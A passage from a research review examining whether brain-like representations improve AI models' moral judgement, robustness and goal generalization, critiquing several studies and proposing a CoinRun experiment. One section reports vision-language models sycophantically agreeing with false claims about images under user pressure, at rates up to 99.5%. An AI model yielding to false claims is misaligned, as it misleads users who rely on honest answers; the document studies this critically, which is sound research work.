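| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 0.271 | 0.273 | 64.1% | 52.9% |

Neither measure improved reliably. The changes in brain score were tiny compared with their standard deviations of about 0.1. The accuracies varied too much to support a conclusion either way, with runs of the same model ranging from roughly chance to over 80%. DeBERTa also had unequal numbers of runs, three on questions alone and nine that included scans. There was no consistent benefit on a harder set of ETHICS questions either.

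The intervention was meant to increase the models' similarity to the brain but failed to, so it can't show whether a more brain-like model would make better moral judgements. The models also predicted activity in areas linked to moral reasoning no better than activity in visual areas, which Karpov and colleagues had included as a control. Even the original brain scores may therefore reflect something other than moral reasoning, such as the length or timing of the text.

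*Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning speech models on scans of several people listening to the same recordings improved the models' fit to brain responses by up to 50%. Pooling data across people might also help with moral judgement, though listening to speech is a different task. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) instead studies the consequences of brain misalignment in language models. Its scans come from people reading stories, including a chapter of Harry Potter, so they concern language more than moral decisions.

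### Giving in to false claims about a picture

*Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* compares 12 existing open-weight vision-language models without changing them. Their vision encoders, which turn images into internal features, come from six families. The researchers averaged each encoder's final features over the image and used them to predict the fMRI responses of eight people to natural photographs. A model's score for a brain region is the average correlation between predicted and measured responses. The early visual region covers V1 to V3 and part of V4, the next stage.

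To test for sycophancy, the researchers showed each model photographs with false claims about them, such as that a clearly visible dog was absent. The model had to agree or disagree. If it disagreed, they pressed harder in a second message, sometimes with invented statistics or appeals to authority. Each model received 6,400 such prompts. The models' rates of eventual agreement ranged from 3.7% to 99.5%.

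Models with higher early visual scores gave in less often, with a correlation of −0.441, which would account for about 19% of the variation between models. The bootstrap confidence interval, from −0.740 to −0.031, barely excludes zero. A one-sided permutation test gives p = 0.071, and an ordinary two-sided test gives about 0.15. The correlation for brain similarity across all regions was only −0.255.

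The researchers also emphasise that the correlation stayed negative whichever model they left out. But any two of these 12 calculations share ten of their eleven models, so they do not independently confirm the result. The correlation was strongest for claims that an object was absent (−0.597, p = 0.040). Of the 30 combinations of brain region and claim type, only this one had a p-value below 0.05, and chance alone would produce one or two. It is not significant after correction for the number of tests.

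Model family is a serious confound. Comparing models with the same type of encoder removes some of the differences between families:

| Pair | Early visual score | Agreed with false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.362 | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.340 | 8.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 0.356 | 60.2% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.338 | 23.5% |
| SmolVLM-500M | 0.350 | 3.7% |
| SmolVLM-256M | 0.329 | 98.6% |

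In the first two pairs, the model with the more brain-like encoder gave in far more often. Only the SmolVLM pair follows the overall trend. Three pairs are too few to establish a rule, but such large differences between models with similar encoders suggest that the training of the language component matters more than the encoder. The researchers conclude that a good encoder is not enough if the language component is too compliant.

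Model size doesn't explain the pattern in any simple way, since the most resistant model has 500 million parameters and the least resistant has 10 billion. But some of the listed sizes are wrong. A model listed at 8 billion parameters has the identifier of a 450-million version, and a Gemma model listed at 1 billion is a 4-billion model. The reported correlations also don't adjust for model size or family.

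Some of the sycophancy rates also look suspicious. The two LFM models have identical rates, and both agreed with exactly 80.7% of the first messages, as did BLIP-2. This would be a strange coincidence if each model had judged the pictures independently. Fixed answering habits or the software that classified the answers might explain it. Every claim was also false, so a model that always disagreed would get a perfect score. Adding true claims would show whether a resistant model was using the picture or just contradicting the user.

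Even a reliable correlation would tell us more about a model's honesty about images than about its values in general. A model that sees an image more clearly has better evidence when a user describes it wrongly, but it may be just as sycophantic when the disagreement is about something else. As a natural next step, the paper proposes training encoders towards early visual responses and measuring sycophancy again.

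### Whether similarity structure carries behaviour

All these approaches assume that a system's behaviour depends on which inputs it represents as similar. Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025), in *BIRD*, tested this without brain data, by copying the similarity structure of a robust network into another network. A teacher first learned to classify corrupted images from a simple dataset. A student that had learned a harder dataset then continued training on clean images with the loss

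$$\alpha L_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\left(1 - \text{CKA}\right).$$

CKA is centred kernel alignment, which Dapello and colleagues used with monkey IT. Here it compares the teacher and student networks on batches of the student's images. The networks don't need to share categories, because the student never copies the teacher's answers.

Pogoncheff and Beyeler measured success as the share of a robustness gap that the student closed:

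$$\frac{\text{accuracy after transfer} - \text{accuracy before}}{\text{accuracy when trained on corrupted images} - \text{accuracy before}}.$$

With a CIFAR-10 teacher and a CIFAR-100 student, BIRD closed 32.6% of the gap on average, compared with 16.2% for the next best method, and raised accuracy over clean and corrupted images by 4.5 percentage points. Matching the teacher's individual activations at the same layers worked less well, which suggests that the pattern of similarities matters more than the exact activity. BIRD also worked when the student was 25 times larger than the teacher.

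This intervention tested the student outside its training distribution, since the student had trained only on clean images. The four types of corruption in the test were also new to the teacher, though some, such as speckle noise and Gaussian blur, resemble types in the teacher's training. The result strengthens Safarani and colleagues' earlier finding that robustness can transfer from one artificial network to another through clean images.

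But the robustness came from the teacher's training on corruptions, not from similarity to people or brains. Across 432 teacher-student pairs, the best single predictor of a student's success was how useful the teacher's features remained under corruption. A brain would therefore be a good teacher only for behaviour that its measured similarities support. Pogoncheff and Beyeler warn that BIRD could also transfer a teacher's biases or harmful behaviour.

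Pogoncheff and Beyeler's language experiments give weaker support. A small GPT-2 model taught larger student models to answer questions, either through its predictions alone or with BIRD added. On science questions, BIRD increased the share of the performance gap closed from 7.8% to 16.1% for one student and from 17.7% to 24.2% for another. On commonsense questions, it helped one student slightly and hurt the other, and on yes-or-no questions neither method helped. All of these tests measured accuracy. Pogoncheff and Beyeler describe honesty and fairness as behaviours one might want to transfer, but they tested neither.

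### The missing experiment

None of these four studies changed a model's similarity to the brain, confirmed the change, and then tested whether a learned goal held up in a new situation. A suitable experiment could use CoinRun, where goal misgeneralization is easy to observe. Researchers would train agents with the same network design, levels and rewards, but vary how the visual part of the network learns:

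- ordinary backpropagation;
- predictive coding with fixed targets instead of weak nudging;
- backpropagation with an added objective to match recordings from monkey V1 or IT;
- the same objective with shuffled recordings or thresholded pixel similarities;
- BIRD with a robust artificial teacher.

Every version of the network should play the ordinary game equally well before testing. One test would add noise, blur and adversarial perturbations to the images while leaving the coin in its usual place. Another would move the coin but leave the images clean. The researchers should also check that a simple classifier can locate the moved coin from the network's activity, so that they don't mistake a failure to detect the coin for a failure to pursue it.

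The experiment should also include conditions with the coin moved in, say, 0.1%, 0.5% and 2% of training levels. A component that helps an agent learn the intended goal should reduce the number of these levels the agent needs to succeed. If matching monkey recordings improved accuracy on noisy images but didn't change this number, better perception would not have helped the agent learn the goal. If matching shuffled recordings reduced the number as much as matching real ones, the benefit would not have come from the brain data.

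Each version would need many copies, since the learned goal can vary with the random seed. Researchers would need about 90 copies per version to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an increase from 50% to 70% in the share that pursue the coin. Training that many copies is a lot for CoinRun but feasible in simpler mazes like Ramanauskas and Şimşek's.

For moral judgement, researchers could scan people's brains as they read Wynn and colleagues' 50 actions, then build the agent's table from similarities between the brain responses. Comparing this table with one built from people's explicit judgements, and with another built from shuffled scans, would help separate the effect of matching brain responses from the effect of matching people's judgements. Researchers could then test the agents on actions from a different area of ethics and on choices in which a harmful action also earns the agent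 money.
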